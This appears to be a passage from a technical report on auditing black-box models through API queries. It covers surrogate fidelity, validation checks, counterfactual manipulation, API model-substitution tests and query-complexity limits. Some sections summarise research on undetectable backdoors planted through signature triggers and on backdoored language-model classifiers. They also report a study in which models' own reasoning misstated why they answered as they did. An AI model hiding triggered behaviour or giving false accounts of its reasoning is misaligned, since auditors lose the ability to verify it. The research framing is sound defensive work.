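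Adding such invented records to the data before evolving the rules helped in some cases. Fidelity under the most extreme change rose from 72% to 89% for a model trained on basketball data, but fell from 33% to 19% for one trained on the Statlog dataset. Verma and Gupta also report large gains for the mushroom data, but their table gives identical results for the mushroom and car data, including the margins of error, so at least one of those rows was probably copied by mistake.

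*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) looks for weak regions during the search. A language model evolves programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. After each crossover or mutation, a second step scores the new program separately on each type of land use and asks the language model to improve it where it does badly. The programs fit recorded observations rather than a queried model, but the same step would work for a surrogate. On the loan API, scoring short and long job histories separately would show the weak region hidden by the 92% average.

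#### The explanation can be too long or too obscure to read

Adobe uses MAGIX in a marketing product to produce daily reports on models that choose what website visitors see. At one financial company, the model uses about 3,300 attributes, and the average report contains close to 300 rules that together match the model's output 71% of the time. Staff scan the rules for patterns that break the law and switch the model off if they find one. Finding no such pattern is weak reassurance, because people tire before they finish the list and the rules fail to predict 29% of the model's choices.

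Short formulas can be unreadable too. Symbolic pursuit, an earlier method, imitated $e^{-3x_0+x_1}$ with a single Meijer G-function containing five fitted constants. Meijer G-functions include most familiar functions as special cases, but each is defined by an integral over complex numbers, and this one had no simpler form. A reader could learn almost nothing from it, although it fitted well, with an R² of about 0.96.

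Evolution also makes programs longer than they need to be, because crossover keeps adding branches that do no harm. Mall and colleagues remove code that cannot affect the output, along with any feature whose weight is less than 5% of the largest weight. An investigator with an API can similarly delete one branch at a time and check the shorter formula against the stored answers, which takes no new queries.

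#### Equally good surrogates can give different explanations

On the same function, $e^{-3x_0+x_1}$, the method of Abroshan and colleagues achieved an R² of 0.996 with a formula that simplifies to

$$0.854\,\exp\!\left(\frac{x_1}{0.0234x_1^2+0.298x_1+0.623}-2.438\,\sin(1.371x_0-0.032)\right).$$

They count this as finding the right form because the outer function is an exponential. But the formula contains a sine where the true function has a straight line. At $x_0=x_1=0.5$, the formula gives 0.369 and the true value is 0.368. If $x_0$ rises to 2, the true value drops to 0.004 while the formula gives 0.59. Someone who trusted the sine term would conclude that the output oscillates as $x_0$ grows.

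The loan API has an even closer pair of formulas, income − 2·debt and income + years − 2·debt, which both agree with it on 91.9% of evenly drawn applicants. The first leaves out time in the job, and the second counts a year in the job as worth a thousand in income, when its true worth is two thousand. The first formula wrongly approves some applicants and wrongly refuses others, while the second never refuses anyone the API approves.

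Correlated inputs make such ties common. In an example from Verma and Gupta, everyone over 25 in the data lives in California and everyone younger lives in Texas. "Over 25" and "lives in California" then predict a model's decisions equally well, whichever of them the model uses. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) similarly object that surrogates in general approximate a model through correlations and need not reflect how it works.

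An investigator with API access can separate some of these rivals by querying an input on which they disagree. One query about a 31-year-old in Texas would settle whether age or state decides that case. The model approves Eva's application, which contradicts the loan formula without years. It refuses an applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 12 and 5 years in the job, which contradicts the other loan formula. These two queries rule out both formulas, although 92% agreement had made each look like a good explanation. For the game-playing programs, an investigator could design a new bot against which two programs predict different moves, and have the language model play it. But no query can separate rivals that agree on every input, even if they work in different ways.

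## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

Both simplified loan formulas that agreed with the API on 92% of applicants were wrong about which inputs matter and how much. An explanation that scores well in the search therefore needs further checks. The table lists six, with the failure each can expose.

| Check | Failure it exposes | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the deciding query | A lucky reading | One, or about 200 if answers vary |
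| Test on inputs the search never used | An explanation that fits only the stored answers | 300 |
| Rerun with new random seeds | One of many answers presented as the only one | Four more searches |
| Run random search at equal cost | An easy problem, or a "smallest" change that isn't the smallest | As many as the search used |
| Test nearby inputs | An isolated quirk of the model | 20 to 100 |
| Try the method on a synthetic model | A method that misses the right answer even when one exists | None |

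### Repeating the deciding query

The deciding query is the one whose answer the explanation depends on, such as the first approval in a counterfactual search. If the API always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating this query once is enough, and the repeat should use the exact values stated in the explanation. The loan API approves our applicant with a debt of 7.99 but refuses them with a debt of 8, so rounding the figure to 8 in the letter would make the explanation false.

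If the model's answers vary, the original input needs repeating too. The language model from the earlier example approves applicants at random with the loan formula's probabilities. It approves the applicant 52% of the time with the proposed change (an income of 35 and a debt of 10) and 31% of the time without it, so a single approval is almost no evidence that the change had an effect. With 100 answers for each input, the expected gap of 21 percentage points is about three times its standard error. Sending all 200 queries in random order protects the comparison if the service changes partway through.

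### Why the searched inputs cannot measure fidelity

A search keeps the candidate that best fits the stored answers, and some of that fit is luck. Suppose it tries 1,000 rules that each agree with the model on 80% of all inputs, and that their errors are independent. If the search scores them on 50 stored answers, there is a 72% chance that at least one rule matches 48 or more. That rule would appear to have a fidelity of at least 96%, although its true fidelity is 80%.

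The stored inputs are also a poor sample. A search chooses each query based on earlier answers, so its queries cluster around inputs that look promising. In the loan search, this let a rule that ignored years in the job match all nine decisions. Even nine independent draws would have been too few, because a rule that disagrees with the API on 28% of applicants has a 5% chance of matching it on all nine.

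The remedy is to draw new inputs from a stated distribution after fixing the explanation. If a rule disagrees with the model on a share *p* of that distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 independent queries is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 .$$

If the rule and the model agree on all 300 fresh queries, the disagreement rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no disagreements, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. One disagreement in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. An investigator who changes the rule after seeing a disagreement needs 300 new inputs to test it, because they used the old ones to choose it.

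The bound applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from. The loan rule with a threshold of 14 would pass any test limited to applicants with 3 years in the job, despite its 12% error rate across the full ranges. The test could also miss errors on much of a rare group, because a group that makes up 2% of applicants contributes only about six of the 300 queries. Bounding the error within that group at 1% takes 300 queries from the group. At the assumed price of $0.001 a call, separate tests for five groups would cost $1.50.

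If the model is noisy, even the best possible rule will sometimes disagree with it. Sending each fresh input twice shows how often the model's answer changes. For yes-or-no answers, the lowest disagreement rate a fixed rule can achieve is between half that rate and the full rate. For example, if the two answers differ 10% of the time, the best rule will disagree with the model on 5% to 10% of queries.

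### New seeds and random search

With one random seed, a search on the loan API might return the answer "cut debt to 7.5", and with another it might return "raise income to 39". Both answers are true, but it would be false to say that the applicant has to pay off debt, and a single run would not reveal this. The investigator should therefore publish the answers from every seed instead of choosing the most attractive one.

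Agreement between a few seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. If debt appears in the answer in five runs out of five, the lower 95% confidence limit on how often it would appear is only about 55% of runs. All the runs also share an encoding, a distance measure and perhaps a generator, any of which could produce the same answer every time.

Random search can test any claim that an answer is the best. It should get as many queries as the evolutionary search used, including those for abandoned runs and for tuning its settings. Finding one smaller valid change is enough to refute "the smallest change is a debt of 7.5". For a mask, a fair comparison uses random masks of the same size. Suppose an evolved mask keeps ten of 50 regions and preserves the output. If 40 of 100 random ten-region masks also preserve it, there is little reason to think those particular ten regions mattered.

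### Nearby inputs

An applicant with an income of 35 thousand and a debt of 10 thousand, as the counterfactual advises, barely passes the loan API's threshold. If their actual figures are equally likely to land anywhere within one thousand of those targets, the API refuses them a quarter of the time. The counterfactual is true of the model but unsafe as advice. Querying the API on 50 nearby inputs would reveal this risk for five cents.

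A counterfactual can also come from a small pocket of the input space where the model behaves oddly. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path, along which the model's output stays the same, connects it to a training example that the model classifies correctly. An unjustified counterfactual sits in a region with no such example, so the model's output there may be an accident of training.

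To look for these pockets, they drew a ball around each input, reaching to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They filled the ball with random inputs, queried the model on them, and grouped neighbouring inputs that the model assigned to the other class. They then widened the search, shell by shell, to see whether each group connected to a real example. Across five combinations of dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

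Actual search methods returned counterfactuals in the pockets less often than this suggests. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods, including Growing Spheres and LORE, on the inputs most at risk. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were justified, and the lowest figure for any dataset was 63%.

The full check requires the training data, which an outsider seldom has. An outsider can do a partial check by querying the model at 20 points on the straight line between the counterfactual and a real case that the model is known to handle correctly, such as an applicant who received a loan and repaid it. If all 20 points get the same output, the real case and the counterfactual are probably connected. A different output at some point doesn't rule out a connection, because a curved path might still join them.

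The starting point of a search also affects what it finds. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks so that a search starting from a person's real data found only a distant counterfactual, while a search starting from slightly altered data found a close one. In one example, the alteration was a half-year change in age. With each of four search methods, the average distance to the counterfactual was similar for two groups of people or communities, so an auditor would probably have judged the networks fair. After the alteration, the average distance for the favoured group fell by a factor of 1.8 to 20. The networks' accuracy was within about three percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks.

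A provider could use this to mislead an auditor, but the experiment also shows how far the result of one search can be from the smallest change. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the largest gap from a factor of 20 to 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Starting from random inputs left a gap of a factor of 4.3. Evolutionary searches start with many candidates, which should make them harder to manipulate, but Slack and colleagues did not test one.

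### Equally accurate models

Later work on stability considers changes to the model as well as to the inputs. Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, distinguishes four requirements for a counterfactual. It should still work if the person carries it out imprecisely, and people with similar data should get similar advice. It should also remain valid after a small update to the model and under other equally accurate models.

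*Model multiplicity* means that several models have about the same accuracy but treat individuals differently. A lender may have chosen one of them almost arbitrarily. Kinjo describes an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another. Earlier researchers had found exact solutions for neural networks whose internals they could read, and a way to combine the recommendations of several classifiers.

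Kinjo's method trains several models on the same data and keeps the most accurate ones. It then treats each model's prediction as a separate objective and runs NSGA-II to find changes, within a distance limit, that are on the Pareto front of those predictions. Kinjo tested it on two artificial functions of five inputs, where one can check whether a recommended change really raises the outcome. The table shows the share of recommended changes that raised it.

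| Method | Smooth function | Function with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter-style search on the most accurate model | 100% | 64% |
| DiCE's genetic search on the most accurate model | 96% | 63% |
| Kinjo's method on three models | 100% | 96% |
| Slope-based search on a neural network alone | 100% | 100% |

The last row contradicts Kinjo's conclusion that optimising over several models is strictly necessary for robust counterfactuals. However, an investigator would have had no obvious reason to choose the neural network, because its average error on the second function was slightly higher than that of the other two leading models. Adding a fourth, much less accurate model to Kinjo's method cut the method's share on that function to 79%. The results also vary between runs, so one run is not enough. Kinjo's tables give 80%, 96% and 97.5% for what appears to be the same setting.

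These tests measure whether advice works in the world, whereas an explanation has to be true of one model, including its mistakes. If a lender's model wrongly raises applicants' scores for some irrelevant detail, a counterfactual that exploits the detail is a correct explanation but bad long-term advice. A change that works on several models would serve the applicant better. Someone with only an API can't retrain the provider's model, but can fit several surrogates to the stored answers, look for a change that works on all of them, and then confirm it with the real API.

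### A model whose answer the investigator knows

The right explanation of a real API can't be looked up, so the investigator tests the method on a synthetic model, where the right explanation is known. The investigator writes a formula with the same number and types of inputs as the real service, imitates the service's rounding and noise, and runs the whole procedure with the same budget. This checks the method, but it doesn't establish that a particular explanation of the real API is true. The loan API has been the synthetic model throughout this report.

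It helps to include a decoy input that is closely correlated with an important one but that the formula ignores. A second useful test is to run the method on a model that gives random answers whatever the input. A method that returns a confident explanation for that model will also return one when a real search has failed.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti that show why such tests are needed. Guidotti compared explanations against known correct ones and found that explanations with high fidelity could still contain serious errors. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the true rule. Methods that rank features missed some important ones and gave others the wrong weight.

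If a method recovers a formula's planted answer in only six runs out of ten, its answer for the real model deserves little trust. Success on the formula is weaker evidence than failure, because the real model may be much harder to explain.

### What counterfactual metrics miss

According to Stefanowski, researchers have not agreed on how to measure a good counterfactual beyond checking its validity. Other measures, such as proximity and plausibility, often conflict, and a new method usually does best on the ones it was built to optimise. Very similar methods can recommend changes to different features. A counterfactual may therefore score well on every published measure even though its recipient would have preferred an equally good alternative that they were not shown.

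One response is to run several methods, keep the Pareto front of their counterfactuals, and choose the one closest to an ideal point that combines the best value of each measure. Stefanowski and colleagues found that this choice was competitive with the best single methods. The procedure makes the compromise between measures explicit, but the measures leave out whether the recipient can use the advice.

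Researchers can instead ask people to judge explanations, but few do. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI in which only 5% focused on evaluating explanations in depth. Stefanowski also describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals. RISE, the random-mask method, came last of three. But some of the respondents' choices correlated strongly with the body parts they had already said were important, such as an elephant's trunk. If the network had recognised elephants by the grass around them, respondents might have rejected an explanation that correctly highlighted the grass.

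### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

A test can avoid this problem by having people, or other models, use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a changed input. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of this kind, built from unexpected behaviour by language models.

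1. They ran a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent based on the same model edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sampled 30 new responses to each edit, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.
4. A judge scored how well these experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept the best-supported cases.

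In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function's output in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. These margins are sensible because the difference between two rates based on 30 responses each has a standard error of up to 13 points. A separate agent also tried to reproduce each edit from its description. It succeeded about 90% of the time, and the test excluded the edits it could not reproduce.

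A predictor model then read the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations.

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary text.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

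The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
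| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Allowing more tool calls or reading more of the conversation made no difference. The tools also did not help with a second target, Qwen3-8B. They had done better in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour.

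The tools' descriptions often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified the first as the cause of the second. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions did so in only three of 479 cases where the edit mattered. They also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

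Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both improved greatly and came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC on new cases. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The training apparently taught them how the target behaves without giving them any special insight into their own workings.

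Training models to write explanations was less successful. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A model's visible reasoning can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B's reasoning attributed its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows to the show being a big hit. But the model chose the show in all 30 responses when it was listed first, and in only four when it was listed last.

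For an investigator with an API, running an edit is better than predicting its effect. One complete investigation cost about $1.90 in calls to Opus, excluding compute for the target model. The prediction test is still useful for judging an explanation produced by a search. One group of readers sees an input, the model's answer and the explanation, while another sees only the input and the answer. Both groups then predict the results of new queries. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, it gave the readers no usable information about those inputs.

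### When the service changes during the work

All these checks depend on the same model answering every query. A fixed version name, such as one that includes a date, is safer than a general name that the provider can point to a newer model, but the provider could still change the model behind a fixed name. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

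Control queries, the fixed inputs sent at regular intervals during a long search, give independent evidence of whether the model has changed. They should include the deciding query and the original input, because a change that matters to the explanation is most likely to show there. The alarm threshold must account for the number of checks. Testing every hour for 30 days at the usual 5% level would produce about 36 false alarms even if the model never changed. Chauvin and colleagues tested hourly and required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

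For text answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of responses to the same prompts. The samples can come from an API and a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API on two dates. The test measures how similar responses are within each sample and between the two:

$$D = \bar{k}_{11}+\bar{k}_{22}-2\,\bar{k}_{12}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{11}$ and $\bar{k}_{22}$ are the average similarities within each sample, and $\bar{k}_{12}$ is the average similarity between the two samples. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. Suppose Monday's responses match one another at 30 positions on average, Friday's also match at 30, and Monday's match Friday's at only 24. Then *D* is 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. To see whether chance could explain this, the investigator shuffles the labels "Monday" and "Friday"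 many times and counts how often *D* is at least 12.

The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, using 25 prompts and ten responses to each. It worked less well when comparing characters instead of tokens, which matters because many APIs return only text. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A user of a closed model has no published weights to compare with, so the test can show that the service has changed but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

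Newer tests deal with providers that swap models only some of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API with a reference copy using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider can't recognise the test and send it to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of running the same model. It met its false-alarm target on 26 honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for a few cents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether a model has changed since an earlier date, and aims to make checks cheap enough for large-scale monitoring.

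Substitution is a particular risk with resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 research papers that used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They audited 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. An explanation built on such a service could pass every other check and still describe the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an endpoint that passes the identity test may fail it later, so testing once at the start is not enough.

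Slow changes in the data can also make an explanation out of date. Stefanowski describes computing counterfactuals for groups of similar cases at regular intervals and comparing the directions of the recommended changes. If the advice for one group shifts from reducing debt towards raising income, the decision boundary has probably moved for that group, even if overall accuracy has hardly changed.

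### What to publish with the explanation

Anyone who publishes an explanation found by querying a model should state:

- the provider, endpoint, exact model version, settings and dates of the queries, and whether the API returned scores or only labels
- the question asked, the encoding, the limits on what the search could change, and the distance measure or replacement values
- the search method, the total number of queries including abandoned runs, and the result of random search at the same cost
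- how many times the deciding query and the original input were repeated, and all the answers
- how the fresh test inputs were drawn, how many there were, the number of disagreements, the resulting upper bound, and the worst result for any group
- the answers from every random seed
- the share of nearby inputs for which the explanation still held
- how often the same method recovered the known answer from a synthetic model
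- the results of the control queries, and what happened to any data collected before a suspected change
- the stored queries and answers, so that other people can test a rival explanation without paying for them again

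## What no affordable number of queries can establish

An explanation can pass every check in the previous section and still leave out something important about the model. More queries would close some of these gaps, but others would remain even if the investigator queried every possible input, because the API's outputs don't contain the missing information.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose the lender's API also takes a nine-digit customer number. One particular number always leads to approval, and the API ignores all the others. An investigator who tries 20,000 distinct numbers at random has a 0.002% chance of finding it. Reaching a 50% chance would take 500 million queries, which would cost $500,000 at the assumed price of $0.001 a call and take about 19 months at ten calls a second.

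Evolutionary search doesn't improve these odds, because every wrong number gets the same score, even one that differs from the right number in a single digit. If the score rose slightly with each correct digit, changing one digit at a time would find the number within 90 queries.

Testing on fresh inputs doesn't help either. If applicants' numbers are random, a surrogate that ignores them can still agree with the API on 99.9999999% of applicants. An exception that rare hardly matters if it is an accident, but someone who knows the number can trigger the exception every time.

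*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies deliberate exceptions of this kind, called *backdoors*. The paper describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company could sell customers a service that makes tiny changes to their applications, for example to the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves them. The model would still pass the bank's accuracy tests, because ordinary applications don't trigger the backdoor.

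A nine-digit number has only a billion values, so a rich enough investigator could try them all. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can prevent this with digital signatures, pieces of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In outline, the altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Even an investigator who can query both models would then have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ.

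The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that no efficient algorithm can forge. This assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. If it holds, no feasible number of queries can show that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. Someone who can inspect the model's code might find this particular backdoor, because the code includes the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors in two simple kinds of model, and under other cryptographic assumptions, these stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

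These proofs show what a skilled attacker could do, but cruder attacks are easier to catch. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested four families of attack on language models that classify a text and give a reason. The attacks often changed the label without producing a reason that fitted the text, so a single query could raise suspicion. Attackers who also disguised the reason weakened this signal, and the paper calls such explanations "useful traces, not certificates".

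The bank can also try to disable a backdoor that it can't detect by adding random noise to each application before giving it to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues find that this defence depends on the bank knowing how large the triggering changes can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it.

### The price of the nearest counterfactual

A query budget can also run out on models without hidden exceptions. A model is *monotone* if increasing any given input can move the output in only one direction. The loan API is monotone, because a higher income, a lower debt or more years in the job never turns an approval into a refusal. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of queries needed to find a monotone model's nearest counterfactual, where distance is the number of features changed.

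Brute-force search tries changing each feature alone, then every pair of features, and so on until the output flips. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and a nearest counterfactual three changes away, this can take 167 million queries, which would cost $167,000 at $0.001 per query.

The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues needs far fewer queries if the model has low *sensitivity*. The sensitivity at one input is the number of features that could each flip the output on their own, and the model's sensitivity *S* is the highest such number across all inputs. The loan API has a sensitivity of 3, the maximum for three features, because our refused applicant could get approval through income, debt or years alone. If the model has *d* features and the nearest counterfactual is Δ changes away, the bounds are as follows.

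| Method | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Brute force | $d^{\,O(\Delta)}$ |
| Algorithm of Blanc and colleagues | $S^{\,O(\Delta)}\cdot\log d$ |
| Any algorithm, on the hardest models | at least $S^{\,\Omega(\Delta)}+\Omega(\log d)$ |

*O* means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times". The proofs don't specify these constants, some of which are in the exponent. If the model with 1,000 features has a sensitivity of 5, the algorithm takes about 1,250 queries when the constant in the exponent is 1, but about 156,000 when it is 2. The bounds therefore show how the number of queries grows, but an investigator can't use them to plan how many queries to make.

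The algorithm saves queries by treating the model as a decision tree and working out only the branches near the original input. An input follows one path through the tree, and that path tests only some of the features. A single change can flip the output only if it is to one of those features, because changing any other would leave the input on the same path. If no single change works, the algorithm follows the new paths these changes lead to and looks for a second change there.

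The lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, and an example shows why such a bound exists. Suppose a lender asks 50 yes-or-no questions and approves everyone with at least six yeses, as well as anyone who says yes to one particular set of five questions. An applicant who answered no to everything could get approval by changing those five answers. Every other set of five leads to a refusal and every set of six to an approval, so each failed query rules out only one set. There are 2,118,760 sets of five, and a search has to try half of them on average, which costs about $1,060. Finding a counterfactual with six changes takes one query. Most applicants would settle for six changes, so it is often sensible not to claim that a counterfactual is the smallest.

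Changing one feature at a time can also waste queries. If a monotone model has 1,000 yes-or-no features but depends on only one of them, testing them one by one takes about 500 queries on average. Switching half of the features at once, checking whether the output changes, and repeatedly halving the features that remain takes about ten. Blanc and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a search needs a number of queries proportional to the number of features, *d*, if each query differs from an earlier one in a single feature. An evolutionary search can avoid this bound by mutating many features at once or by recombining very different candidates.

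### Guaranteeing that a rule has no exceptions

The earlier rule "everyone with an income of at most 30 and a debt of at least 22 is refused" has exceptions that 1,000 random applicants would probably miss. An investigator who knows that the loan API is monotone can find one with a single query, using the most favourable values the rule allows: an income of 30, a debt of 22 and 20 years in the job. The API approves this applicant, so the rule is false, whereas a refusal would have proved it.

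*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find such rules. The paper defines a *certificate* as a set of features whose values in the input guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. For monotone models with *n* yes-or-no features, a 1988 algorithm by Dana Angluin finds one with about *n* queries. The algorithm starts with all the features that support the output and tries to remove each in turn, keeping only those whose removal would break the guarantee.

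Their own algorithm needs at most about $k^8\log n$ queries, where *k* is the smallest number such that every input has a certificate of at most *k* features. They prove that any algorithm needs at least about $k\log n$. If *k* is 3 and the unknown constant is ignored, their upper bound is lower than Angluin's only for models with more than about 110,000 features, so the older method is the better choice for most tables of data.

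With high probability, the new algorithm returns a certificate of at most *k* features that has no exceptions, but this guarantee holds only if the model is monotone and *k* is as small as the investigator assumed. Queries can't confirm that a model is monotone. One approved customer number in the middle of the range would make the loan API non-monotone, and random queries would almost certainly miss it. Assurance that the model is monotone has to come from elsewhere, such as how the provider built it.

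Without monotonicity, finding a certificate of $k$ features takes a number of queries at least proportional to $2^k$ in the worst case, and $2^k$ is about a billion when $k = 30$. Even checking a proposed certificate can take too many queries. If a rule fixes 10 of 50 yes-or-no features, it covers 1.1 trillion inputs, and any one of them could be an exception.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid needing this many queries by allowing a small error. Their algorithm works on any model with yes-or-no features, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the typical size of a certificate. In return, its rules may have some exceptions, and it may fail on some of the inputs it has to explain, so the guarantee doesn't cover a particular applicant. Both error rates are calculated over inputs in which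 every feature is equally likely to be yes or no. Real applicants' features are usually correlated, so the guarantee may not hold for most of them either.

### Questions that stay hard with the model in hand

Even with a complete description of the model, an investigator may be unable to compute an explanation in a reasonable time. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares four questions across three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

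| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can *k* or fewer changes flip the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do *k* or fewer features guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

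NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, anyone can test whether three given changes flip a network's output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast algorithm for one could be used to solve them all quickly. For coNP-complete problems, the "no" answers are quick to check, since one exception refutes a rule. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

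The smallest number of feature changes that alters a linear model's output is easy to find because the features don't interact. An algorithm can rank the features by how far flipping each one would move the score, then flip the top ones until the output changes. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so no such ranking works in general.

The fast algorithms and the labels in the table do not depend on any unproved assumption. But NP-completeness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved claim that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast algorithm. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further assumption about a hierarchy of complexity classes, that the first question is harder for deeper networks, for example with 36 layers rather than 6. The assumption behind undetectable backdoors is stronger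 than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could forge any signature. The lower bounds on queries in the previous two sections hold in any case, because they depend only on how much information each answer supplies.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) consider the expression of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the size of the changes to a penalty for missing the desired score. They prove that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best. The proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs. The factor can be so large because the expression includes the penalty, whereas the number of changes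 alone could never exceed the minimum by more than a factor of *d*.

Their survey of earlier results also shows that useful additions can make an easy problem hard. Finding the nearest counterfactual of a single linear model is fast, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also pass a neural network's plausibility check, or if the model is a group of linear models that vote.

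All these hardness results describe the worst case. A particular neural network may be easy to explain, and a model with three inputs, like the loan API, certainly is. Almost nothing is known about the average case or about continuous inputs. Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to accept a counterfactual with useful properties instead of looking for the best one. Investigators already use evolutionary search this way.

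### What an attribution cannot tell you

Even an exactly computed attribution can lead to false conclusions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness lets people read attributions as shares of the score. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which, like GEEX, adds up slopes along a line.

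The problem arises even with a single input feature. Three models score an applicant by income alone, and the score changes linearly between the incomes shown. The applicant earns 30 thousand, and the baseline is an income of zero. Because income is the only feature, its attribution must equal the score at 30 minus the score at 0 to satisfy completeness.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 20 | Score at 30 | Score at 40 | Attribution of income | Effect of a raise |
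|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | Helps |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 | Hurts |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Helps |

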